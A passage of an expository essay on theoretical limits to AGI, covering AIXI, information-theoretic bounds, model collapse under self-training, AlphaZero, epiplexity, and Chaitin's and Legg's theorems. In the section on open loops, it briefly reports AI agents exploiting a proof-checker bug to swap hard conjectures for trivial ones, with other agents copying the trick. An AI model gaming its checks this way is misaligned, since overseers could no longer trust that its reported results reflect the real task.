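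*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Micah Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) argues that real datasets are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. If they were, almost none could be compressed, but real ones can be. Suppose a program can reproduce the yes/no labels of 10,000 photographs, given the photographs themselves, and is 1,000 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. If the labels had been set by coin tosses, the chance of such a program existing would be less than 1 in 2^1,000, by the counting argument for Kolmogorov complexity, so the labels must have a pattern.

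Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks tend to favor simple patterns, and that language models produce simple sequences more readily than complex ones even before training. Networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields. A single learner can therefore be useful across several kinds of real problem without separate assumptions for each.

This answers the argument that the no-free-lunch theorems make broad learning impossible. It does not show that a preference for simplicity is enough for every task people handle. Some patterns might be simple but very hard to find, and learning others might require data that nobody has collected.

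### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

One formal theory defines what it would mean to do well at every computable task, with simple tasks counting for more. It builds on a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The method assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the data so far. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method then adds up the weights of the programs that output each possible next symbol and predicts the symbol with the highest total.

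Suppose a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones. The program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and all the programs together have a weight of at most 1. Whenever the predictor makes a mistake, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, and the predictor discards them, so the total weight falls by at least half. The 100-bit program is never wrong and keeps its weight, so the total can never fall below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence goes on.

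AIXI is Marcus Hutter's extension of this idea from prediction to action. At each step, an agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and finds the plan with the highest expected total reward. It takes the first action of that plan, observes what happens, and repeats the calculation.

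Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a matching measure of intelligence in 2007, which they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every computable environment. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description, so getting half the possible reward in the simpler environment adds 512 times as much to an agent's score as getting full reward in the more complex one.

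AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure because it chooses its actions to maximise the same weighted sum. But nobody can build it, because finding the weights requires determining which of infinitely many programs fit its history. Some of these programs will run forever without producing the next observation, and because the halting function is uncomputable, no method can identify all of them in advance.

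Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but it is still far too slow to be practical. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is about as long as a 12-letter word in ordinary computer text. A computer that checked a billion billion programs every second would need about 40,000 years to make one decision.

Universal intelligence has an upper bound that no physical machine can reach. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats this bound as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, well beyond both human-level AGI and systems more capable than large human organisations. The impossibility of building AIXI therefore does not rule out AGI.

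### How the choice of programming language matters

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the reference machine that runs it. The choice of language makes little difference to prediction. If a program that translates one language into another is 50 bits long, the predictor that made at most 100 mistakes might make up to 150 after the switch, which is still very few in an endless sequence.

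The choice of reference machine can matter much more for an agent that acts. Suppose AIXI can press a button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone earns 0.1 of the possible reward, and pressing it would in fact earn 0.9. But the reference machine has a very short program for a world in which pressing the button ends all reward forever, so AIXI gives that world a probability of 95 percent. The expected reward for pressing is then 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and AIXI leaves the button alone. Since it never presses the button, it never finds out that it was wrong. If the reference machine made the two worlds equally likely, the expected reward for pressing would be 0.45, and AIXI would press the button.

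A predictor escapes this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the results of what it did.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave very badly, and that scores on the Legg-Hutter measure depend entirely on that choice. An earlier result had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, because whenever another agent would act differently, there is a computable environment that rewards only what the first agent does.

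Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees this as one case of a wider mistake. Descartes thought of the mind as a separate substance that controls the body, and Bennett argues that AI researchers separate software from hardware in a similar way. A program does nothing until a machine interprets it, and its success then depends on that machine's surroundings. It therefore makes no sense to call a program the most intelligent possible without saying what runs it.

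Bennett's alternative starts with what Bennett calls an abstraction layer, a finite set of statements that a particular physical system can express. A task consists of inputs and correct outputs, and a policy is a rule that restricts which outputs the system can give. When several policies fit the examples equally well, Bennett recommends choosing the weakest, meaning the one that rules out the least.

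The weakest rule is not always the shortest. Suppose a new waiter has served only tea, and always with milk. "Serve everything with milk" is shorter than "if the customer orders tea, serve it with milk", and both rules fit what he has done so far. But the longer rule is weaker, because it allows steak to be served with or without milk. Bennett reports a proof that choosing the weakest policy is the most efficient way to learn from examples, and experiments in which weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones.

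The proof assumes that every task expressible in the abstraction layer is equally likely, because Bennett thinks any other choice would treat the environment as if it preferred some goals to others. This is a substantial assumption, and someone who expects waiters to face some tasks more often than others has no reason to accept it. A different abstraction layer would also give a different set of tasks. Bennett's objection to AIXI rests on Leike and Hutter's results, so it is convincing without this assumption. The objection weakens claims about how intelligent a program could be in theory, but it doesn't make human-level AI any harder to build.

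### Naming the meaning that a limit rules out

Anyone who proposes a limit should say which meaning of "general" it rules out before drawing a conclusion about AGI. LeCun's count and the no-free-lunch theorem rule out success at every possible task. The uncomputability of AIXI rules out a perfect score across all computable environments. Without a further argument, none of these results applies to the range of tasks that people handle.

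Goldfeder and colleagues make an argument about resources. If a system with limited energy tries to learn infinitely many tasks, they argue, the energy for each one shrinks towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. They doubt that one AI could predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as a specialist in each. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks overlap, as arithmetic helps with both invoices and recipes, but they point out that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

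This may well rule out a single system that equals the best specialist at everything. But an AGI would only need to match people, and the range of tasks people can do is finite, with many tasks sharing skills. To show that the argument limits AGI, someone would have to estimate how much capacity those tasks need together and show that no affordable system could have it.

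## Tracing where a system's information comes from

A system with enough capacity for every human task would still depend on the information it receives. Several arguments against AGI start from this fact, and a good way to test them is to draw the path that information takes:

world → data → model → output

The next step is to mark every point where information can enter the system. Suppose a garden centre offers its customers a language model that identifies plant diseases.

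| Point in the chain | What can enter there | At the garden centre |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records that people or instruments have made of the world | Books about plant diseases, labelled photographs |
| Model | Designers' choices and feedback during training | Botanists' corrections of its practice answers |
| Output | Anything the system receives while it is in use | A customer's photograph, a web search, a soil test |

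The model can also affect the world and learn from the result, for example by advising a customer to water less and asking for another photograph a week later. This adds an arrow from the output back to the world.

A closed system receives no new observations, feedback or instructions from outside during the period considered. The garden centre's model is closed while it writes an answer from memory, but open over a week in which customers send it photographs. Anyone who applies a theorem about closed systems to an AI therefore has to show that the AI stays closed for the whole period the argument covers.

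### Why processing can't add information

The data processing inequality is a theorem about the chain from some fact about the world (X) to the data (D) to the trained model (Z). It assumes that training uses nothing related to X except the data. In symbols, I(X;Z|D) = 0, which means that someone who already has the data learns nothing more about X from the model.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z provide together equals what one of them provides plus what the other adds, and the sum can start with either:

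I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The last term of the top line is zero by assumption, so

I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z)

The subtracted term is the information that training lost. It can't be negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D). The same reasoning applies to the step from model to output, as long as nothing else enters at that step. Random numbers inside the computer don't change this, because they have no connection with X.

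Suppose someone tosses three fair coins and hides each under a cup. There are eight possible results, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. The only data are a note that the number of heads is odd. This leaves four possibilities (heads on the first coin only, on the second only, on the third only, or on all three), so the note has supplied 1 bit and 2 bits of uncertainty remain. However long a computer analyses the note, it can't get more than that 1 bit, and its best guess about all three coins would be right one time in four.

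Lifting the first cup adds another bit. If the coin shows heads, only two possibilities remain, and lifting the second cup then settles the third coin as well. Li and colleagues extend the bound to cover new observations of this kind, which they call S:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

After the first cup, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. A second copy of the note would add nothing, while a sensor that misreads the first coin one time in ten would add 0.531 bits.

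The note alone doesn't help anyone guess a single coin, which is still equally likely to be heads or tails. But someone who has seen two of the coins can use the note to work out the third. The value of new data therefore depends on the information a system already has, and a single measurement can be worth more to a well-informed system than to an ignorant one.

The inequality doesn't specify how large I(X;D) is. The text that language models learn from records centuries of human observations, so this limit is high for most facts that people know, and later sources can raise it.

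### How little a closed program's complexity can grow

There is a similar bound for Kolmogorov complexity. Take a deterministic program that runs without any input. One way to describe its state after t steps is to give the program and its starting state, then add "run this for t steps and print the state". Writing down the number t takes about log₂ t bits, so

K(state after t steps) ≤ K(start) + log₂ t + small terms

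Here "start" includes the program itself. The small terms cover the fixed instruction and the bits that mark where the number t ends. For a billion steps, log₂ t is about 30 bits and the marking takes about 10 more. Running the program for another billion steps raises log₂ t by only 1 bit.

This limits what a program can achieve alone less than it seems to, because it applies only to the length of the shortest description. As with the digits of π, a short program can list the first million prime numbers. But someone who needs the millionth prime, 15,485,863, has to run the program or ask someone who has.

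### Why AlphaZero could still become superhuman

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses these suggestions to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to match the search results and the winner of each game, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Genewein and colleagues describe this as repeatedly distilling the results of search back into the network.

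Suppose the rules, the training code and the random-number seed total a million bits, and training takes 10²¹ steps. Since log₂ 10²¹ is about 70, the finished network has a complexity of at most about 1,000,070 bits, plus small terms. By this measure, training added almost no complexity, although it turned a network that played at random into a superhuman player.

The data processing inequality isn't an obstacle either. The rules of chess already determine the best move in any position, so training only has to make that information usable. Epiplexity, a recent measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data, is an attempt to quantify this kind of gain.

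AlphaZero therefore refutes the argument that a system can't become more capable without new information from outside. It doesn't show that self-play would work everywhere, because the rules of chess determine who won, while tasks like diagnosing a plant's disease have no rules that determine the right answer.

### When a language model trains on its own writing

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) examines whether a language model could keep improving by training on text it wrote itself. This matters for predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system designs a better one.

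In Zenil's formal setting, P is the distribution of real text and Q_t is the distribution of text that the model produces in round t. The training text for the next model contains a share α_t of real text, and the current model writes the rest:

P′_t = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Training minimises log-loss, the average of log₂(1/Q(x)) over the training text, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. With unlimited text and a model that can represent any distribution, the next model therefore equals the mixture. If there is no real text, the mixture is just Q_t, the current model's distribution, so the next model is an exact copy of the current one.

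For example, suppose that where either word would do, human writers choose "while" 60 percent of the time and "whilst" 40 percent, but a model chooses "while" 70 percent of the time and "whilst" 30 percent. A new model then trains on an unlimited amount of the first model's text. Its log-loss on that text is 0.881 bits per choice if it copies the 70/30 split, and 0.912 if it uses the true 60/40 split. Because training reduces log-loss, it pushes the new model towards the first model's mistake.

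Each round multiplies the error by 1 − α_t, where α_t is the share of real text in that round's mixture. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, an error of 10 percentage points falls to 0.1 after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below 5 points. The share of real text shrinks towards zero in both cases, but the error does so only in the first, because those shares add up to an unlimited total.

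In an earlier version of his paper, Zenil claimed to prove that models inevitably degenerate as the share of real data approaches zero. The calculation above shows why this is wrong, and in the current version he no longer presents it as a universal law. He now sees the danger in "epistemic closure", a loop in which the system increasingly generates its own candidates, training targets and evaluations.

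### Model collapse

With a limited amount of text, the copy is no longer exact. If a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model writes 1,000 words, the word has a 37 percent chance of never appearing. A new model that exactly matches the word frequencies in that text will then never use it, nor will any later model in a closed loop. Zenil's calculation also implies that the chance of two randomly chosen words being different shrinks, on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/N per round, where N is the number of words. With 1,000 words, this chance halves in about 700 rounds. With a trillion words, that would take hundreds of billions of rounds, although the rarest words would still be at risk. Real training also introduces its own errors, which can speed up the decline.

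In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degraded when each generation trained on the output of the last, an effect called model collapse. Rare events disappeared first, and the output became steadily less varied. Other researchers warned that AI-written text on the web could gradually spoil the training data of future models.

Collapse is most severe when synthetic data replace real data. In follow-up work, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevented collapse by keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to them. Developers can do the same by keeping old text when they generate new text.

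Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how serious the problem is. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call collapse a separate obstacle to self-improvement, and cite a finding that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can cause it. But in that finding "collapse" means that larger training sets stop improving performance. Suppose the model that uses "while" 70 percent of the time writes 1 percent of the training text, and real writers, who use it 60 percent of the time, write the rest. With enough of this text, a new model will learn to use "while" 60.1 percent of the time. More text of the same mixture will never correct the 0.1-point error, but the error doesn't grow from one generation to the next.

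### What opens the loop

Zenil compared closed and open loops in a small experiment with 48 hidden rules that each generated a sequence of zeros and ones. A program started with eight digits and chose a rule that fitted them, then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, where it added its own predictions, it then predicted 64 further digits with 53.8 percent accuracy, little better than guessing. When it instead received the true digit at a random position, its accuracy reached 99 percent. When it could choose the position where its prediction was least certain, its accuracy reached 100 percent.

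In every version, the program chose a rule that agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so checking for consistency would not have revealed which loop was improving. The experiment is artificial, and true digits predictably help more than guesses, but it shows how little outside information a program may need.

Most work on self-improving AI uses open loops. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement as improvement without continuous human supervision, which allows outside help from verifiers, teacher models and automated tests. They call the process a closed loop, but they mean that it runs automatically, and an automatic process can still take in new information at every step.

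A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer, such as a test suite for software or a program that checks mathematical proofs. A model might generate 100 randomly varied solutions to a programming problem, then train on the three that pass the tests. Each pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most 1 bit, but a model can collect millions of verdicts. Genewein and colleagues note that in 2026 OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them with proofs that a computer can check.

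A proof checker's verdict follows from its rules, so an ideal reasoner learns nothing new from it. It helps a real model as search helped AlphaZero, by doing work the model can't do reliably itself. A simulator can do this too, and can also supply facts about the world that its builders included. Software tools such as web searches retrieve information that was missing from the training data. Users supply facts about their own situations, and experiments reveal facts that nobody knew.

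An open loop can still go wrong if the feedback is poor. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge answers without fixed criteria, using its own earlier judgements as training data. It became stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers it was judging had stayed the same. They also trained a judge on correct solutions from one family of models and incorrect ones from another. The correct solutions tended to be longer, so the judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. It improved again once they balanced the data.

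Even a formal verifier can be faulty. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. The loop was open, but for those problems the checker's verdicts no longer gave any information about whether the agents had proved the original conjecture.

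### Zenil's call for symbolic model synthesis

According to the full title of Zenil's paper, AGI and superintelligence "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". Zenil uses "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building an explanation that a system can run or test, such as an equation, a program or a causal diagram. The system works out what each explanation predicts, checks that against independent evidence, and keeps the explanations that pass. For instance, "list the even numbers" explains the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts that 10 will come next.

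Zenil argues that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this ability, because log-loss rewards accurate prediction of text and has no term for finding the process that produced it. In another experiment, several methods had to continue a binary sequence from 16 digits. Methods that searched through a list of possible rules reached between 64 and 75 percent accuracy, compared with 54 percent for a small neural network. However, the true rule was always on the list, which the network didn't have. Giving equal weight to every rule that fitted the digits produced the best average accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a preference for short programs is the key to accurate prediction.

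The paper's conclusions are more modest than its title. Zenil gives no date or probability for AGI, and doesn't claim that every self-training system collapses or that symbolic model synthesis would be enough for general intelligence. Zenil also accepts that a neural network might learn to do this synthesis internally or with tools. A coding agent that writes a program, runs it and revises it after a failed test already does part of what Zenil asks for.

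The argument therefore refutes the prediction that a language model could become ever more intelligent just by imitating its own writing. It doesn't apply to AI systems that test their ideas, and developers now try to improve systems by having them do this.

### The data wall and the abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss two ways the supply of information could hinder progress from human-level AGI to superintelligence. One is the "data wall", the prospect that developers will run out of good new data. Models are growing faster than the supply of new text, and some researchers estimate that the shortage will arrive this decade.

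Genewein and colleagues reply that computing power can produce more data. A model can spend extra time searching for better answers, and its developers can train the next model on those answers, much as AlphaZero learned from its own searches. Agents can also gather experience in simulators, as DeepMind's Adaptive Agent did by training on a very large set of automatically generated tasks. Millions of users provide further data, and better algorithms could learn more from each example. They conclude, though not with certainty, that the data wall may slow progress without stopping it.

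*Grounded Scaling* (2026) also argues that the main problem is a lack of reliable environments to learn from, and that more computing power alone won't solve it. One of its formal results is that the chance of completing a chain of k steps falls as δᵏ, where δ is the chance that each step succeeds. If each step works 99 percent of the time, a 50-step task succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. The paper proposes a set of commercial environments as the remedy and presents them as investment opportunities, so it offers less on information that no business supplies.

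The "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that AI systems trained mainly on human writing can't go beyond human concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because this requires an agent whose experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. The paper illustrates the idea with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on an equally large amount of text that contains only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity.

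This thought experiment combines two obstacles, a lack of concepts and a lack of observations. Before Newton, nobody had measured the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit that later helped to confirm general relativity. A person with the same library would face the same obstacles. A fairer test would be whether the model could discover Newton's law of gravity, since the library would include Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Newton used. If the model failed even with the relevant observations, that would be better evidence of a barrier to new concepts.

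Genewein and colleagues also reply that large groups of systems might achieve much more even if each system stayed near human level, and that systems that learn by acting in the world might form concepts missing from human writing. The barrier they describe would hold a single system at roughly the level of AGI, so it would not rule out AGI.

### When ideas arrive faster than experiments

A system that forms new concepts about the physical world still has to test them, which Genewein and colleagues call the embodied bottleneck. An AI might propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but cells grow and chemicals react at their own speed, and some systems are too complex to simulate accurately. Progress would depend partly on how fast people and machines can run experiments.

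Human science shows signs of this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise describes experimental validation as expensive and slow.

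The survey records scientists' impressions, and a longer list of ideas may partly reflect some that aren't worth testing. Even so, its results are what we would expect from the chain for questions that existing data can't settle. AI can quickly generate hypotheses from those data, but new facts arrive only as fast as someone can run the experiments. Choosing experiments better could make each one more informative. Likewise, in Zenil's test, the program that chose its own questions found the hidden rule in about five rounds on average, compared with about seven for random questions.

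## Separating missing information from missing computation in reasoning

Some discoveries need no new observations. A mathematician proves a theorem by working out what follows from statements that other mathematicians already accept. A popular argument is that AI can never discover anything because it can only rearrange what its training data contain.

A person may not know the answer to a question because they lack the information that would settle it, or because they have all of that information but haven't yet worked out the answer. The argument sounds like a consequence of the data processing inequality, but it confuses these two cases.

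### The scandal of deduction

If a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it is true in every situation where the axioms are true. Someone who is certain of the axioms has no possibilities left to rule out, so in Shannon's terms

H(theorem | axioms) = 0

By this measure, a student who knows Euclid's axioms learns nothing from Pythagoras's theorem. In the early 1970s, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", because people plainly do learn things by reasoning.

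Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. A reasoner starts with many descriptions of the world that look possible, and it can take a lot of work to discover that some of them contradict the axioms. Surface information counts the descriptions that the reasoner has ruled out so far, so deduction can increase it. Depth information counts all the descriptions that contradict the axioms, whether or not anyone has noticed, so deduction leaves it unchanged.

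Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in 2009 that Hintikka's method doesn't go far enough, because it assigns no surface information to arguments that use only "and", "or" and "not", although these can be extremely hard. Sudoku is an example. Its rules need only those three words, and the printed numbers in a properly made puzzle determine every empty square, but people still spend an hour solving one.

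Shannon's measure of information applies to an ideal reasoner who immediately sees every consequence of what it knows. A computationally bounded observer, which is a learner or reasoner with limited computing time, can still learn something new by working out the consequences of facts it already has.

### Tomorrow's coin toss and the factors of a number

Nobody can work out the result of tomorrow's fair coin toss from today's records. The uncertainty is 1 bit, and only a new observation can remove it, however long a supercomputer studies past tosses.

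The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so once the number is given, the uncertainty about its factors is 0 bits. Someone who tries the primes in order, starting with 2, finds on the 24th attempt that 8,633 = 89 × 97. Finding two prime factors takes much more work as the number gets larger, although checking them still takes a single multiplication. In 2020, a team led by Fabrice Boudot factored a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core.

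One can tell these cases apart by asking whether unlimited computing time would produce the answer. It would for the factors but not for the coin. Many practical questions lack both information and computation. A weather forecast, for instance, improves with more measurements and with a faster computer.

Missing computation can look exactly like missing information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has a million, the string's entropy is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. But an observer who doesn't know the seed would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities to find it, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion per second. If the generator is good, no quicker method predicts the string noticeably better than guessing, so the observer can't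 in practice distinguish it from a million coin tosses.

### Three paradoxes

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many misleading beliefs about machine learning come from ignoring the observer's limits. It describes three conclusions that seem to follow from Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories but conflict with experience.

Pseudorandom generators produce strings that nobody can predict, and AlphaZero learned strategies that are not in the rules of chess. Both examples seem to conflict with the claim that a deterministic process can't increase information.

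The order of the data also doesn't matter in Shannon's theory. Two primes followed by their product contain as much information as the product followed by the primes. But a reader who sees 89 and 97 first can easily predict 8,633, while a reader who sees 8,633 first has to factor it to predict the primes. If the primes were large, the second reader would find both parts of the message unpredictable.

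The remaining paradox is closest to the "rearranging" argument. A language model learns to match the probabilities of its training text, and no model can predict the text better than the process that produced it, so it seems that a model can't learn anything that process didn't use. Finzi and colleagues answer with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name the detective reveals at the end of a murder mystery, a model has to work out who did it from the clues. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues, and so never had to work this out.

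### Splitting data into structure and noise

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures how much structure a computationally bounded observer can extract from data. The definition considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. It picks the program P\* with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions. The two parts of the smallest total have separate names:

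S_T(X) = |P\*| is the epiplexity

H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P\*(X))] is the time-bounded entropy

Take a million tosses of the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. A 50-bit program that models the coin as fair gives a total of 1,000,050 bits. An 80-bit program that sets the probability of heads at 90 percent needs only about 469,000 bits for the data, so its total is smaller. The epiplexity is therefore 80 bits, which measures how little there is to learn from the record, and the time-bounded entropy is about 469,000 bits, which measures the noise.

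The time limit can change the answer completely. Imagine that an observer has to predict how a set of simulations will end from how they began, and that the final states contain a million digits altogether. Three programs are available:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to record the endings | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess every digit | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 | One second |
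| Use a catalogue of recurring patterns | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 | One hour |
| Run every simulation exactly | 500 | 0 | 500 | One year |

An observer with one second of computing time has to guess, and the data looks like noise. With an hour, the observer does best with the catalogue, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. With a year, the observer can run the simulations and needs only 500 bits. The observer with an hour has to learn far more than the one with a year because a large catalogue replaces a long calculation.

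Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. A rough method is to add up how much worse the network's predictions were during training than at the end. If a network needs 5 bits for each of the first 1,000 words, 4 bits for each of the next 1,000 and 3 bits from then on, the estimate is 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 bits. A more rigorous method usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the figures.

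### Testing the measure on simple rules

In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used a row of 64 cells, each black or white. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

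By the older measures, all the rules are alike. The final row follows from the starting row, so its conditional entropy is zero. Each rule takes only 8 bits to specify, so its conditional Kolmogorov complexity is tiny as well. The models' results were very different:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the final row is the starting row moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
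- Rule 30 produces patterns that look random. The models made no progress, so the time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and there was almost no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide. The models kept improving slowly as they trained, and the epiplexity was high.

The results for rule 30 depend heavily on the observer. An ordinary program can find the final row by updating 64 cells 48 times, or 3,072 simple operations. The models failed because they had to give the answer without writing down the intermediate steps. In another test, with rule 54, models that could write out intermediate rows did worse than models that couldn't when they had little computing power. Above a certain threshold they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself, and the epiplexity fell sharply. A model that can reason step by step may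 therefore find a simple rule where another finds noise or a long list of patterns.

A related experiment tested Sutskever's point about the murder mystery. The data came from applying rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, but the models couldn't see some of the starting cells. If five are hidden, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible starting rows, and a perfect predictor has to narrow them down as it reads the result. The program that made the data only runs the rule forwards, so it never does this. The models learned to predict as well as possible, although the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

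A more natural test used chess games. Some models were trained on the moves of a game followed by the final position, and others were given the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order is harder and had higher epiplexity. After further training, both groups were equally good at chess puzzles, but the models given the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead.

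### What epiplexity changes and what it leaves alone

These results undermine any argument that a learner can gain nothing from a text that follows from data it already has. Only a learner with unlimited time would gain nothing. The results also undermine the claim that a model trained to imitate human writing can learn only the skills that went into the writing.

The mathematical support is weaker than the experiments. One theorem is that a pseudorandom generator greatly increases time-bounded entropy, but the increase is in noise rather than structure. For structure, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which guarantees a minimum on the order of 20 bits for a million digits. Both theorems assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe but nobody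 has proved. The large amounts of structure in text and chess games were measured rather than proved, and better programs might one day describe the same data more briefly.

Epiplexity doesn't change what a learner can know about the outside world. If nobody has looked under the cup, a learner can't work out how the coin landed, however much structure the data contains. High epiplexity doesn't guarantee usefulness either, because a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task its developers care about.

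### Chaitin's theorem

Some limits do apply to reasoning itself. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough that a program can check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1974, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a constant L such that it can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L.

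The proof uses a hypothetical program that goes through every possible proof in order of length. When it finds a proof that some string has a complexity above 10,000 bits, it prints that string and stops. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules and the search instructions, which might take 5,000 bits, and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. It is therefore about 5,014 bits long, yet it prints a string that supposedly no program of 10,000 bits or fewer can print.

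So the search found a proof of a false statement. The system could also follow the short program step by step and prove that it prints the string, which would make the system inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, and the search never ends. The same reasoning works for any number well above the length of the search program. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

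The theorem limits what can be proved rather than what can be known. By the counting argument for Kolmogorov complexity, a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of at least 999,980 bits, but no ordinary formal system can prove this for that particular record. Adding the claim as an axiom only moves the limit, because the axiom has to contain the whole record and so makes the system about a million bits longer.

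Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of one specific kind of statement, for both people and computers, if they accept only what follows from fixed axioms. Other statements can be far more complex than the axioms and still be provable. For example, the statement that the same record of a million tosses is equal to itself is as complex as the record, and far more complex than the axioms of arithmetic, but it has a one-line proof. So Chaitin's suggestion that ten pounds of axioms can't yield a twenty-pound theorem, which would be a strong form of the rearranging argument, isn't true in general.

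### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a simple program could learn to predict a very wide range of sequences. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof builds a sequence that a given predictor can never learn. Each new digit is the opposite of what the predictor outputs when run on the digits so far. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always expects the last digit to repeat. It will get every digit wrong in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a person could easily continue.

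The program for the difficult sequence consists of the predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the instruction is 50, the sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits must therefore be at least 9,950 bits long, because a shorter one would fail on the sequence built from it. The limit also holds under a lower standard, such as being right 60 percent of the time, because the predictor gets every digit of that sequence wrong.

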